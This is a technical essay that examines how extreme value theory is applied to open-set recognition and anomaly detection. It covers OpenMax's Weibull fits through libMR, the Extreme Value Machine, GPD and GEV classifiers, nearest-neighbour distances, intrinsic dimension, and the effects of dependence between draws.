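The best-known defence of fitting the top values directly comes from the work on meta-recognition that Bendale and Boult cite. *Meta-Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2010) studies systems that compare an input, the probe, with a gallery of known classes and score each class. At most one score comes from the correct class, and the others are non-match scores. Scheirer and colleagues fit a curve to the top scores, excluding the highest, and check whether the highest is an outlier. If it is, they predict that the system has recognised the probe correctly.

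They recognised that this needed justification, and wrote that "just being in the tail is not sufficient" to invoke extreme value theory. They argued that the top N values drawn from any distribution D still come from D. They criticised earlier work on target detection, which had used the GPD, for relying on intuition on this point.

In their own justification, Scheirer and colleagues divide the gallery into "portfolios", independent subsets of the classes. The best score in each portfolio is the maximum of a sample, so by the theorem on maxima, the best scores of large portfolios should follow an extreme value distribution. The highest scores in the whole gallery are the largest of these best scores. They conclude that the top scores follow an extreme value distribution, and that it is a Weibull distribution if the scores are bounded.

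The step from boundedness to a Weibull limit has the gap described in the previous section. The portfolio step has a separate problem, because the method never forms any portfolios. It takes the top n scores of the whole gallery, and these are all portfolio maxima only if each one falls in a different portfolio. That requires at least n portfolios, but the theorem on maxima needs each portfolio to be large. In one of Scheirer and colleagues' experiments, on image retrieval, the fit used 25 of the 50 scores, so the portfolios could hold at most two scores each on average. The theorem gives little support for a Weibull fit to the maxima of such small samples.

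OpenMax uses a much smaller share of its sample but has the same difficulty. If we randomly split the 1,224 distances of the example class into portfolios of six, the chance that the 20 largest all fall in different portfolios is about 45%. With portfolios of 51, it is below one in 100,000. If we instead chose the portfolios after seeing the distances, so that each of the top 20 had its own, the portfolios would no longer be independent random samples, and the theorem would not apply to their maxima.

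Even if every top value were a portfolio maximum, the portfolio argument would not support fitting a GEV or Weibull curve to the top values. They would be the largest of the portfolio maxima, and so would come from the upper tail of a GEV distribution. The calculation that linked the two theorems in the previous section applies to this tail too, and gives a GPD with the same ξ, which is the same curve that the exceedance theorem gives.

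We can also answer Scheirer and colleagues' original worry without portfolios. They were right that the top values come from D, but the exceedance theorem describes this part of D. Extreme value theory therefore applies to the top scores, but it leads to the family already used in the target detection work.

### What the meta-recognition experiments can support

On one face recognition algorithm, the meta-recognition method mispredicted success or failure about 10% of the time at the setting where its two kinds of error were equally common, against 20% for a threshold on the original score. On two other face recognition algorithms, Scheirer and colleagues compared Weibull, reversed Weibull and GEV fits to the top 75 scores, about 14.5% of the total. The Weibull and reversed Weibull fits gave similar results, and both beat the GEV fit. The researchers took this to confirm that the Weibull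 was the right choice for bounded scores.

I think the comparison is weak evidence for that. It measures how well each fit predicts recognition errors, not how closely the curve follows the scores. The GEV family includes the reversed Weibull, so the GEV fit could have chosen the same curve. It may have lost accuracy because it also had to estimate the type of tail. The reversed Weibull has an upper limit and the ordinary Weibull does not, so if both perform almost equally well, the experiment can't show which kind of tail the scores have.

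Extending these results to OpenMax requires a further step, because its sample and test value are different. Scheirer and colleagues sample one probe's scores against many classes and test the top score from the same list. OpenMax samples many images' distances to a single class mean and tests the distance of a new image. This suits the theorems better in one respect, because images of one class more plausibly share a distribution than scores against hundreds of different classes do. But Scheirer and colleagues also require the gallery to contain enough classes, and this requirement has no counterpart in OpenMax.

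### How libMR positions the tail

OpenMax does the fit with libMR's FitHigh function, which is for scores where "larger is better", according to the library's PyPI page. OpenMax passes it distances, where larger is worse, but the function still works because OpenMax only needs it to fit the largest values. Bendale and Boult write in the notes to their released code that libMR's Weibull fit is "slightly different" from that of MATLAB's standard function.

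Differences may come from the position of the tail. The usual Weibull fit takes the logarithm of each value, so all values must be positive. Subtracting the smallest tail distance u from all 20 distances makes the smallest 0, which has no logarithm. A fitting routine can avoid this by then adding a positive constant T, so that it fits the curve to y + T, where y = d − u. In OpenMax's notation, the shift is then τ = u − T, and the curve starts a distance T below the tail.

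The PyPI page mentions that libMR's fitted objects keep the "transforms" needed to compute scores, but it gives no value for a constant T. The value matters because T affects which curves the fit can produce. If T is large compared with the spread of the tail, the fit cannot produce the exponential curve.

To see this, let κ and λ be the fitted shape and scale, and define m = λ − T and β = λ/κ. Then

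((y + T)/λ)^κ = (1 + (y − m)/λ)^(λ/β).

When T is large, so is λ, and the right-hand side approaches exp((y − m)/β). The Weibull score therefore approaches

w = 1 − exp(−exp((y − m)/β)).

This is the Gumbel distribution for minima, the mirror image of the Gumbel limit for maxima. It has a long tail towards small distances and an extremely short upper tail. Exceedances have the opposite shape, with most just above the threshold and fewer at larger distances.

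We can work out how badly this curve fits the case that most favours OpenMax, exponential exceedances with mean s. Measure y in units of s. With a large sample, maximum likelihood chooses β to satisfy

β = E[y · exp(y/β)] / E[exp(y/β)] − E[y],

where E means the average over the exceedances. For exponential exceedances the right-hand side is 1/(β − 1), which gives β² − β − 1 = 0 and so β = 1.618, the golden ratio. The location is then m = 2β · log β = 1.557. The same method gives κ = 2.12 and λ = 2.27 if T equals s. The table shows the share of the tail that lies beyond each distance, according to the true distribution and to the two fitted curves.

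| Distance above the threshold, in units of s | True share beyond | Fitted share beyond (1 − w), T = s | Fitted share beyond (1 − w), T very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 84% | 68% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 16.4% | 26.9% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.039% | 0.023% |
| 8 | 0.034% | 9 in a billion | 5 × 10⁻²⁴ |

Far from the class mean, the fitted curves reach 1 much too quickly. At 8 units above the threshold, the true share of distances beyond that point is about one in 3,000, but the curve for a very large T puts it at practically zero. Beyond about 7.4 units, the score on that curve rounds to exactly 1 in standard double-precision arithmetic, so all inputs past that distance get the same score, however far away they are. An exponential curve would not round to 1 until about 37 units.

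This may also help explain why Scheirer and colleagues found that meta-recognition often performs well when the top score counts as an outlier only above a confidence level of 1 − 10⁻⁸. To reach that level, a value has to lie 18.4 units above the threshold on an exponential curve, but only 6.3 units above it on the curve for a very large T. Such an extreme level makes sense if correct matches score enormously higher than non-matches, or if the fitted curve rises much faster than the scores justify. Their results don't show which explanation is right.

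For OpenMax, the error far out matters less than the error near the threshold. OpenMax multiplies the activation of the top-ranked class by 1 − w, so 5 units above the threshold both curves reduce an activation of 10 to almost nothing, 0.07 under the exponential curve and 0.002 under the curve for a very large T. At the threshold, the exponential curve gives a score of 0 and leaves the activation at 10, while the curve for a very large T reduces it to 6.8. Under that curve, an ordinary member of the class that lies farther out than 98% of the others would lose about a third of its activation. The curve for a very large T also gives a score of about 0.1 to a distance 2 units shorter than any used in the fit.

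libMR users can check whether this applies to their own fits by looking at the fitted shape, κ. Because κ = (T + m)/β, a large T produces a large κ. In the exponential example, a T of 1,000 units gives a κ of about 619, whereas a correct fit would have κ = 1. A κ in the hundreds mostly reflects the ratio of the added constant to the tail's spread and gives almost no information about the tail's shape.

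### A method that uses true maxima

*COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) builds a detector on extremes without fitting an extreme value distribution. For each image, it records the largest and smallest of the numbers entering each activation layer of a network. These are true maxima and minima over blocks whose size is fixed by the network's architecture, and every training image supplies new ones. This is the kind of data the theorem on maxima requires, although the numbers within a layer are neither independent nor identically distributed.

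Rajasekaran and colleagues nevertheless do not fit a GEV curve. They report that the extremes at each layer have a single-peaked distribution for inputs from the training distribution. They apply a Yeo-Johnson power transform, which makes skewed data more symmetric, and rescale the results to mean 0 and variance 1. A network with r activation layers then gives 2r numbers per image. They measure how far a new image's numbers lie from the training average using a Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for each number's spread and the correlations between numbers. Before inverting the covariance matrix, they add 1 to its diagonal, a value that worked well across all the networks and datasets they tried.

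A single peak is weak evidence about the tail. Most members of the GEV family have one peak, but so do the normal distribution and any Weibull distribution with κ above 1. COMBOOD doesn't depend on the extremes following a GEV distribution, because it uses them as inputs to a distance and takes no probability from extreme value theory. It assumes instead that the transformed extremes are roughly normal, which could also be wrong in the tail.

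The extremes were useful mainly for unknown inputs very different from the training data. Rajasekaran and colleagues call the results on unknown inputs more similar to the training data "far from satisfactory". COMBOOD therefore adds a second score, based on the distance to the nearest training images in the network's penultimate layer, after scaling every activation vector to length 1. Rajasekaran and colleagues argue that the two scores complement each other because scaling discards the vectors' magnitude and the extremes recover some of it. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the combination reached an AUROC of 91.13% on similar unknown images, compared with 90.64% for the nearest-neighbour distance alone.

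## The smallest distances between points

For the smallest distances, a limit theorem leads to a Weibull distribution. The probability of finding a point within a short distance of a given point grows as a power of that distance, and the power is the dimension of the space, so geometry largely fixes the index ξ. For the largest distances, extreme value theory leaves ξ open, and it depends on how the features are distributed. The Weibull limit is relevant to the Extreme Value Machine and to methods that use nearest neighbours, but not to OpenMax, which fits the largest distances.

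### From dimension to Weibull shape

Take a fixed point x₀ in a space of p dimensions, and let D be its distance to a random draw from a distribution with density f. If f is continuous and positive at x₀, it is nearly constant over a small ball around x₀, so the probability of landing in the ball is roughly the density times the volume:

P(D ≤ δ) ≈ f(x₀) · V · δ^p.

V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in p dimensions, which is π^(p/2)/Γ(p/2 + 1), where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. In two dimensions, V is π. Halving δ divides the probability by the constant factor 2^p, so the distances satisfy Gnedenko's condition for a Weibull limit.

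With x₀ held fixed, the distances from it to n independent draws are i.i.d., and the smallest exceeds δ when all n do, which has probability (1 − f(x₀)Vδ^p)^n. Setting δ = t · (n f(x₀) V)^(−1/p) turns this into (1 − t^p/n)^n, which approaches exp(−t^p). For large n, the smallest distance therefore approximately follows an ordinary Weibull distribution with shape κ = p and scale λ = (n f(x₀) V)^(−1/p), and the negated distances have ξ = −1/p. For 1,000 points spread uniformly over a unit square, λ is 0.018, and a point well inside the square has its nearest neighbour within 0.015 half the time.

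Vignotto and Engelke (2020), in *Extreme value theory for anomaly detection*, the published version of their 2018 paper, prove this for any x₀ in the interior of the support (the region where draws can occur) at which f is continuous. The result also requires f(x₀) to be positive. *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) contains a counterexample without this condition, though it uses the example for a different purpose. One of its point sets lies in a plane, and the probability of a point within r of the centre is exactly r⁴. The density is then proportional to r², which is continuous but zero at the centre, and the Weibull shape is 4 instead of 2. The missing condition matters little in practice, since a random draw from f has zero probability of landing where f is zero.

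Vignotto and Engelke also remark that their results apply to any distance, but the shape depends on the distance. Two directions at a small angle θ have a cosine distance of about θ²/2, and directions in p dimensions have p − 1 degrees of freedom. The probability of a cosine distance below δ therefore grows as δ^((p−1)/2), so the shape is (p − 1)/2.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

The number of coordinates can overstate the dimension of the data. If the points lie on a curved surface of dimension d, the probability near one of them grows as δ^d, however many coordinates the surrounding space has. In 2017 Michael Houle proposed a definition of dimension that uses only distances, which *LDReg* (2024), a paper on training networks without labels, adopts. Let F be the distribution function of the distance from a given point. The local intrinsic dimensionality at that point is the limit,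 as r shrinks to 0, of

r · F′(r) / F(r).

If F(r) = C·r^p, the local intrinsic dimensionality at distance r equals p for every r. *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (2024) states that as two neighbourhoods shrink, the ratio of their probabilities approaches the ratio of their radii raised to the power of the local intrinsic dimensionality. This is Gnedenko's condition, so wherever the local intrinsic dimensionality is positive and finite, it is the shape parameter of the Weibull distribution for the nearest distance.

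We can estimate the intrinsic dimension d without knowing the density. Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the density is uniform within r₂ of the point, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in that ball, so the chance that r₂/r₁ exceeds μ is μ^(−d). *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018) builds an estimator on this ratio, so it needs uniform density only at that scale.

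### The Extreme Value Machine's theorem

For every training point x_i, Rudd and colleagues fit a Weibull curve that starts at zero to the k smallest margin distances, the half-distances to points of other classes. Their inclusion function is

Ψ(x_i, x′) = exp(−(‖x_i − x′‖/λ_i)^κ_i),

which is 1 minus the Weibull score. It is near 1 for an input x′ close to x_i and falls towards 0 with distance. The largest Ψ over a class's training points serves as the probability that the input belongs to the class, and the system labels the input unknown if no class reaches a cut-off. To save memory, Rudd and colleagues drop training points that another point of the same class already covers with a Ψ of at least 0.5. In their first batch of ImageNet classes, 16,309 of 64,817 points remained.

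The Margin Distribution Theorem assumes sufficiently many points from other classes and a continuous, non-degenerate margin distribution, and concludes that the smallest margin distances for x_i follow a Weibull distribution. Its proof infers the Weibull limit from the fact that distances are bounded below by zero, which is invalid, but the ball argument can replace that step. If the other classes together have a positive, continuous density at x_i, the smallest margin distance does have a Weibull limit, with shape κ = p, which the theorem does not state.

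### The k smallest distances are not k minima

The k smallest distances are exceedances, as Vignotto and Engelke object, and the ball argument shows what their distribution should be. Among distances below a small threshold u, the share that lie below δ is

(δ/u)^p.

This is a power law, and also the GPD with ξ = −1/p and an endpoint at zero. Its density increases up to u and is zero beyond it, whereas a Weibull density with κ above 1 rises to a peak and then falls. The review *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) likewise uses the GPD for values past a threshold. Work on intrinsic dimension is less consistent. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) treats the k nearest distances as draws from a GPD, "a form of power-law distribution", while *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local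 Intrinsic Dimensionality* describes the same threshold excesses as Weibull-distributed.

A Weibull curve fitted to a power law gets the wrong shape. If D follows the power law, log D has variance 1/p². The logarithm of a Weibull variable has variance π²/(6κ²). Equating the two gives κ = πp/√6, or about 1.28p. Rudd and colleagues fit by maximum likelihood, which is further off. For a large sample from the power law, the likelihood equation reduces to (κ/p)² = κ/p + 1, so κ is about 1.62p. The fitted curve then depends only on the true share, whatever the dimension:

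| True share of the k distances below δ | Share according to the fitted Weibull curve |
|---|---|
| 100% (at the threshold u) | 93% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 10% | 6.1% |
| 1% | 0.15% |
| 0.1% | 0.004% |

The fit is tolerable in the middle and poor for the very smallest distances, which are the ones the theorem describes. The fitted curve also differs from the distribution of the minimum. In two dimensions with k = 20, the smallest margin distance has a median of about 0.19u, but the fitted Ψ falls to one half at 0.66u, so the region it includes around x_i is about three and a half times as wide as the theorem implies. In 16 dimensions with k = 75, the two values are 0.75u and 0.95u. The gap shrinks in high dimensions because all the small distances are then nearly equal.

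### Separated classes and the cut-off

A Weibull curve that starts at zero assumes that points of other classes can lie arbitrarily close to x_i. Vignotto and Engelke point out that this fails when there is a gap between the classes, since no distance can then be smaller than the gap. (Their text has the distance bounded "from above", but the argument needs a bound from below.)

Real classes may seldom have sharp edges. Two normal distributions, for example, overlap everywhere, so the endpoint is zero and the theorem applies, but the sample needed for its approximation to hold can be enormous. Suppose two classes are two-dimensional normal distributions with unit variances and centres 6 units apart, and x_i sits at the centre of one. The other class's density changes by a factor of about e within 1/6 of a unit of x_i, so the small-ball approximation is accurate only at distances well below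 that. We would have to draw about five billion points from the other class to expect even one within 1/6 of a unit. In any ordinary training set, overlapping classes like these would be indistinguishable from separated ones.

When a gap separates a point from the nearest other class, the k smallest distances form a narrow band far from zero. The fitted κ is then large, but it measures the ratio of the gap to the width of the band and has little to do with dimension. Rudd and colleagues report that fitted values of 1 and 2 occur, but that κ is generally larger. Either a high dimension or a gap would produce large values, so we cannot identify the cause from κ alone. The resulting Ψ is a soft step at roughly half the distance to the nearest other class. It is reasonable to call this a margin, but defining it does not require extreme value theory.

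Vignotto and Engelke's next objection concerns the cut-off on Ψ. Rudd and colleagues choose it by holding out some known classes and treating them as unknown or, on a dataset of letters, by a formula that uses only the numbers of classes in training and testing. For 15 known classes and 11 unknown ones, the formula gives about 0.07. It requires the number of test classes, which is unknown once a system is in use. Neither procedure sets the false rejection rate, and Ψ alone cannot determine it, because Ψ describes distances to other classes and contains no information about distances within a class.

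The objection that Vignotto and Engelke consider most important applies whatever curve is fitted. The Extreme Value Machine gives wide margins to a class that lies far from all the other known classes. If an unknown class is closer to that class than the other known classes are, the machine accepts inputs from the unknown class as members of the isolated one. The distance between cats and lorries, for example, is a poor guide to how far an unfamiliar animal will be from cats. Vignotto and Engelke warn against tuning on held-out known classes for the same reason.

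### The GPD and GEV classifiers

Vignotto and Engelke propose two replacements that ignore the distances between known classes and pool all the training data into one. The GPD classifier measures the distances from a new input to the training points and takes the k nearest, r₁ to r_k, with the next one, r_(k+1), as the threshold. It then estimates

ξ̂ = −(1/k) · Σ log(r_(k+1)/r_i).

Under the power law, the average of these logarithms is 1/p, so ξ̂ approaches −1/p as k grows, provided k/n shrinks to zero. For an input outside the support, all the nearest distances approach the same positive number, their ratios approach 1, and ξ̂ approaches 0. The classifier rejects an input if p·ξ̂ is too close to zero. In their 2018 version, Vignotto and Engelke derived the same formula as the maximum likelihood estimate for a GPD with its endpoint fixed at zero, which has only one free parameter. Apart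 from the choice of threshold, −1/ξ̂ is also the usual estimate of local intrinsic dimensionality.

An input that passes could still lie in a sparse region, so the classifier also estimates how large a ball around the input must be to hold a share 1/n of the known distribution. The estimated radius is r_(k+1) · k^ξ̂, and the classifier rejects the input if this radius is too large. Vignotto and Engelke set both cut-offs by running the procedure on each training point as though it were new, so that it rejects at most a chosen share α of them. This addresses their complaint about false rejections, as long as new inputs from known classes behave like the training points. It also makes the factor p harmless, because multiplying every ξ̂ by the same number doesn't change the ranking or which training points fall past the cut-off.

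The GEV classifier is simpler. It finds each training point's distance to its nearest neighbour and fits a GEV curve with negative ξ to the negated distances. It rejects a new input if the curve's probability of a nearest-neighbour distance at least as large as the input's is below α. Unlike the Extreme Value Machine, it fits its curve to real minima, one for each training point. Vignotto and Engelke nonetheless call it heuristic. The Weibull limit holds for a fixed x₀, with a scale that depends on the density there. The scale therefore differs between training points in dense and sparse regions, and a mixture of Weibull distributions with different scales is generally not Weibull.

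For a two-dimensional normal distribution we can work out the mixture. In the limit of many points, the chance that a random point's nearest neighbour is farther than t is

(1 − e^(−z))/z, with z proportional to n·t².

At small t, the probability of a nearest neighbour within t still grows as t², so the exponent is unchanged. At large t, the probability of a nearest neighbour farther than t falls only as 1/t², more slowly than under any Weibull curve. About 1% of points have a nearest neighbour at least eight times as far away as the median. Under a Weibull curve with κ = 2 and the same median, that share would be near 10⁻¹⁹. Fitting a smaller κ could remove part of the difference.

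This asymmetry matters because unknown inputs show up as large nearest-neighbour distances, where the mixture harms the fit most. Szatkownik, Decelle and colleagues (2025), in *PRIVET*, instead use small distances to look for synthetic records, such as generated genomes, that lie suspiciously close to a real training record. They fit only the lower tail, where they argue that the mixture over points behaves like a single extreme value distribution.

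Vignotto and Engelke compared the methods on a toy problem in two dimensions. The training set had 600 points from three normal distributions, and the test set had 800 points from these three and a fourth, unknown one. They placed the unknown class near one known class that was far from the other two. The Extreme Value Machine reached an AUROC of 0.853, the GPD classifier 0.997 and the GEV classifier 0.999. The estimates ξ̂ were close to −1/2 for known inputs, as the theory predicts, and much closer to 0 for unknown ones.

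The test confirms that margins between known classes can mislead, but it is not evidence that the GPD or the GEV is a better curve than the Weibull. The GEV classifier's score always falls as the nearest-neighbour distance grows, so ranking by that distance alone, with no curve, would also have reached 0.999. The paper's two tests on real data used 16 measurements of letter shapes and 21 clinical features. It left features from neural networks for later work.

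### Features with 4,096 dimensions

For ImageNet, Rudd and colleagues used 4,096 activations from a layer of AlexNet as features, and they replaced Euclidean with cosine distance because Euclidean margins performed poorly. If these features filled their space, the Weibull shape parameter would be 4,096 for Euclidean distance and about 2,047 for cosine distance. But the derivation holds only as the distance shrinks to zero, and in thousands of dimensions no realistic sample contains a small distance.

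Consider a normal distribution with d independent entries of variance 1, and a point at a typical distance from its centre. For d = 4,096, the distance from this point to a random draw is usually about 90.5, and only one draw in a million comes closer than 86.4. Even the nearest of a million neighbours is thus almost as far away as an average one. The local exponent r·F′(r)/F(r), which should equal the dimension in the small-distance regime, is far below it:

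| Dimension d | Shape promised by the limit | Local exponent at the one-in-a-million distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 20 | 19 |
| 100 | 100 | about 62 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | about 500 |

At a distance of 30, the exponent for d = 4,096 would be about 3,950, close to the limit. The chance of a draw within that distance is around 10^(−1,367).

This especially weakens the GPD classifier's test of ξ̂. Suppose an unknown input lies √2 times as far from the centre as the known ones, an enormous deviation in 4,096 dimensions. The exponent at its one-in-a-million distance is about 580, compared with 500 for a known input. An estimate from 20 neighbours has a standard error of about 22%, so the test could hardly distinguish the two, whereas in two dimensions it separated −1/2 from 0. The radius step would still detect the input easily, since its nearest neighbours are more than 20 units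 farther away than a known input's, but that step is close to using a plain nearest-neighbour distance.

Szatkownik and colleagues argue that nearest distances tend to a Weibull distribution with shape d when d is small, but that for large d the lower tail looks normal and the limit is a Gumbel distribution. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which lets n grow with d fixed, and a Weibull curve with a very large κ is almost identical to a Gumbel curve for minima. Szatkownik and colleagues fit both curves and keep the one with the higher likelihood. Across image, genetic and tabular datasets, the fitted curves agreed well with distances from held-out data. The largest deviations were at the smallest probabilities, for the 1000 Genomes data and CelebA, a set of face photographs. The agreement is partly due to how they chose the range for each fit, which was by inspecting the data for a range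 where the curve fits. The results are still evidence that extreme value curves can describe small distances in high-dimensional data, but the shape has to be estimated from the data, not taken from the number of coordinates.

The theory would support Weibull fits much more strongly if the features had a low intrinsic dimension. The table would then apply with d as the dimension of the surface on which the features lie, and at d = 20 a million points nearly reach the limit. Rudd and colleagues did not measure the intrinsic dimension of their AlexNet features, and their ImageNet fits used about half of the training points, so most of the fitted distances were ordinary rather than extreme. Intrinsic dimension is also difficult to measure. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) lists the curse of dimensionality, dependence on scale and sensitivity to the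 underlying distribution as problems for existing estimators. Scale matters here because features might follow a 20-dimensional surface at large scales but scatter off it in all 4,096 directions at small ones. The exponent would then be about 20 over a middle range of distances and would rise again at shorter distances.

A low intrinsic dimension would help with distances between points of the same class, but it makes the Extreme Value Machine's assumption less accurate. Two low-dimensional surfaces in a 4,096-dimensional space normally don't intersect, or meet only in a thin set, so nearly every training point x_i lies some distance h from the surface of any other class. A point on that surface at a distance s from the spot nearest to x_i is about h + s²/(2h) from x_i. If the surface has dimension d, the probability that a point falls within s of that spot grows as s^d. The smallest distance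 to the other class therefore has a Weibull limit with shape d/2 that starts at h, while the Extreme Value Machine's curve starts at zero.

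## Dependence between distances

Both limit theorems assume independent draws. Distances from a fixed point to independently drawn inputs are independent, but the Weibull methods depart from this setup in several ways, some of them harmless.

### Where dependence enters

OpenMax measures each training image's distance from a class mean that includes the image itself, so every distance depends slightly on every image in the class. If the activation vectors are normally distributed, the squared distances of any two images from that mean have a correlation of 1/(n − 1)², where n is the number of images in the class. For the class with 1,224 images, this is less than one millionth, so we can ignore it.

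Distances between pairs of training points are more strongly related. Two distances that share the endpoint x_i are both large when x_i is an outlier, and for normal vectors their squares have a correlation of 1/4. This affects methods that pool distances from many starting points, such as the GEV classifier, which fits one curve to the nearest-neighbour distances of all training points. It does not affect a single fit of the Extreme Value Machine or the GPD classifier, because each fit uses only distances from one point, which we can treat as fixed.

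The network's weights are another source of dependence. Training fits them to all the images, so replacing one training image and retraining would change every distance a little. No simple formula gives the size of this effect.

The images may also be dependent. A collection can contain near-duplicates, such as ten photographs of the same lizard taken within a minute. Networks also often train on altered copies of each image, like flipped or cropped versions, and a fit that includes four copies of an unusual image will contain four large distances instead of one. OpenMax uses ten crops of each image but avoids this problem by fitting a separate curve for each crop.

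Distances can be independent even when a class contains clusters. If a class contains adult lizards and hatchlings and we draw each image independently from the whole class, the distances are i.i.d. draws from a mixture. They become dependent when people collect the images in groups, so that one hatchling makes another more likely.

We can get closest to the ideal by freezing the network, computing the class mean from one set of held-out images and measuring the distances of a second set from that mean. Given the network and the mean, the second set's distances are independent if its images are.

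### Dependence that reduces the effective sample size

Statisticians have worked out what happens to maxima when nearby draws in a sequence are dependent, as with daily temperatures. Herrmann, Hofert and Nešlehová (2024), in *Limiting Behavior of Maxima under Dependence*, restate the classical conditions, which are due to Ross Leadbetter. The sequence must be stationary, meaning that its joint distribution stays the same when we shift it along. The mixing condition D(u_n) then takes two groups of draws, A and B, at least s positions apart, and requires that

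|P(all of A and B ≤ u_n) − P(all of A ≤ u_n) · P(all of B ≤ u_n)| ≤ α(n, s),

where α(n, s_n) tends to 0 for some gap s_n that becomes negligible relative to n. In other words, whether one stretch of the sequence stays below a high threshold tells us almost nothing about a distant stretch.

Under this condition, if the rescaled maxima converge to a non-degenerate limit, there is a number θ between 0 and 1, the extremal index, such that for large n

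P(M_n ≤ x) ≈ F(x)^(θn).

The maximum of n dependent draws behaves like the maximum of θn independent ones. If the maximum of independent draws from F has the GEV limit H, the maximum of the dependent draws has the limit H^θ, which is a GEV distribution with the same ξ because the power changes only the location and scale.

A second condition, D′(u_n), rules out clusters of large values. It requires that the sum

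n · Σ P(X_1 > u_n and X_j > u_n), for j from 2 to n/k,

become negligible as n grows and then k grows. If both conditions hold, θ = 1 and the dependence has no effect on the limit.

In a moving maximum, each Y_i is the largest of the latest m independent draws Z_i from a Fréchet distribution, divided by m. One very large Z produces m large values of Y in a row, which brings θ below 1. The maximum of n values of Y has exactly the distribution F(x)^((n + m − 1)/m), where F is the distribution function of a single Y, so θ = 1/m. With m = 4, the maximum of 1,224 values of Y behaves like that of about 307 independent ones.

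The distribution of a single draw does not change, so the exceedances over a high threshold still approximately follow a GPD with the same ξ. The fit has less information, however, because with m = 4 the 20 largest values would come from about five large values of Z. Treating them as 20 independent distances therefore overstates the fit's precision. Including four copies of every training image would have much the same effect.

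Dependence can also weaken the guaranteed accuracy of the approximation. Herrmann and colleagues cite an upper bound of 3/log n on the error in any probability for the maximum of n independent normal draws. For 1,224 draws, this bound is 0.42. Their own upper bound for normal draws with the dependence of the moving maximum with m = 4 is 0.81. The true errors may be much smaller, but neither bound guarantees much at this sample size.

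### Nearest-neighbour distances that share points

Vignotto and Engelke recognise that the distances in their GEV classifier are not independent. They write that the dependence "seems weak enough" to apply extreme value methods anyway, but they do not measure it. We can check this claim for points scattered uniformly over a plane.

Two points that are each other's nearest neighbour contribute the same distance twice. Suppose x has its nearest neighbour y at distance r. Then x is also the nearest neighbour of y if no other point lies within r of y. Part of the disc of radius r around y overlaps the disc around x, which contains no other points, and the remaining part has about 0.61 times the area of a full disc. If a share q of all points have a nearest neighbour farther than r, the chance that the pair is mutual is therefore q^0.61. This chance averages 62% over all points, so about 31% of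 the fitted values are repeats.

The dependence differs between the two ends of the distribution. For the smallest distances, the chance q of a mutual pair is close to 1 and nearly every value appears twice, so the extremal index is 1/2. At the distance that only 1% of points exceed, q is about 6%, and it falls towards 0 for still larger distances. The GEV classifier rejects inputs with large distances, so in this setting Vignotto and Engelke's remark is reasonable for the distances that matter most to them. Near-duplicate images would strengthen the dependence, but mostly among the small distances, because each image in such a pair has a very close neighbour.

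### Draws that share a common factor

The mixing condition suits sequences with a natural order, but the images in a class usually have none. If the images are i.i.d. and the training procedure treats them alike, for example by shuffling them at random, the resulting distances are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Exchangeable draws can be dependent, and the dependence between two draws does not weaken as they get farther apart in the list. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, for one large family of exchangeable sequences, the mixing condition holds only if the draws are independent.

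Bruno de Finetti proved that the draws in an infinite exchangeable sequence are i.i.d. given the value of some shared random factor. Simeon Berman used this in 1962 to find the limiting distributions of their maxima. Given the factor, the rescaled maximum has approximately the distribution H^A, where H is a GEV distribution and A is a positive number that depends on the factor. Its unconditional distribution is approximately the average of H^A over the possible values of A, and an average of GEV distributions is generally not a GEV distribution.

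For example, let V and E_1, E_2, … be independent exponential draws, and let X_i = log(V/E_i), with the same V for every i. Each X_i has a logistic distribution, and if the X_i were independent, their centred maximum would converge to a Gumbel distribution. But n times the smallest of E_1, …, E_n is again exponential, so the maximum M_n of X_1, …, X_n, minus log n, has the same logistic distribution for every n and does not converge to a Gumbel distribution.

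The maximum of some dependent draws still has a GEV limit. In one exchangeable family that Herrmann and colleagues describe, the maximum of n draws behaves like the maximum of n^(1/a) independent draws, where a is a constant of at least 1. With a = 2, the maximum of 1,224 draws would behave like the maximum of 35 independent draws.

Equally correlated normal draws have a very different limit. Let Z_0, Z_1, Z_2, … be independent standard normal draws, and let

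X_i = √ρ · Z_0 + √(1 − ρ) · Z_i.

Each X_i is standard normal, and any two have correlation ρ. The term with Z_0 is the same for every draw, so it adds the same amount to the maximum:

M_n = √ρ · Z_0 + √(1 − ρ) · max(Z_1, …, Z_n).

The maximum of the independent draws is approximately b_n + a_n·G, where G has a Gumbel distribution and a_n = 1/√(2 log n). Therefore

M_n − √(1 − ρ) · b_n ≈ √ρ · Z_0 + √(1 − ρ) · a_n · G.

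As n grows, a_n shrinks to 0, so the Gumbel term vanishes. The shifted maximum tends to a normal distribution with variance ρ, although the maximum of independent normal draws would have a Gumbel limit.

The Gumbel term vanishes slowly. The table shows how much each term contributes to the spread of the maximum for 1,224 draws.

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation from the shared term | Standard deviation from the individual draws |
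|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

Going from a thousand draws to a million reduces the individual part by only about 30%. In their review of the statistics of sums and extremes, *Global fluctuations in physical systems* (2008), Clusel and Bertin give the general rule for a correlation ρ that may shrink as the number of draws n grows. The limit is Gumbel if ρ·log n tends to 0, normal if it tends to infinity, and a sum of independent Gumbel and normal variables if it tends to a positive constant. They also show that a shared shift can give the maximum any limiting distribution. If each draw is v + y_i, where v is the same for all draws and the y_i are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the maximum tends to v + 1, and v can have any distribution.

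### Which case trained features resemble

These results describe how the maximum varies if we repeat the whole process, including the draw of the shared factor Z_0. A Weibull fit uses a single sample, in which Z_0 has one value. Given Z_0, the normal draws above are independent, and their exceedances approximately follow an exponential distribution, as they would without the shared term. The fit therefore estimates the tail for new draws with the same Z_0.

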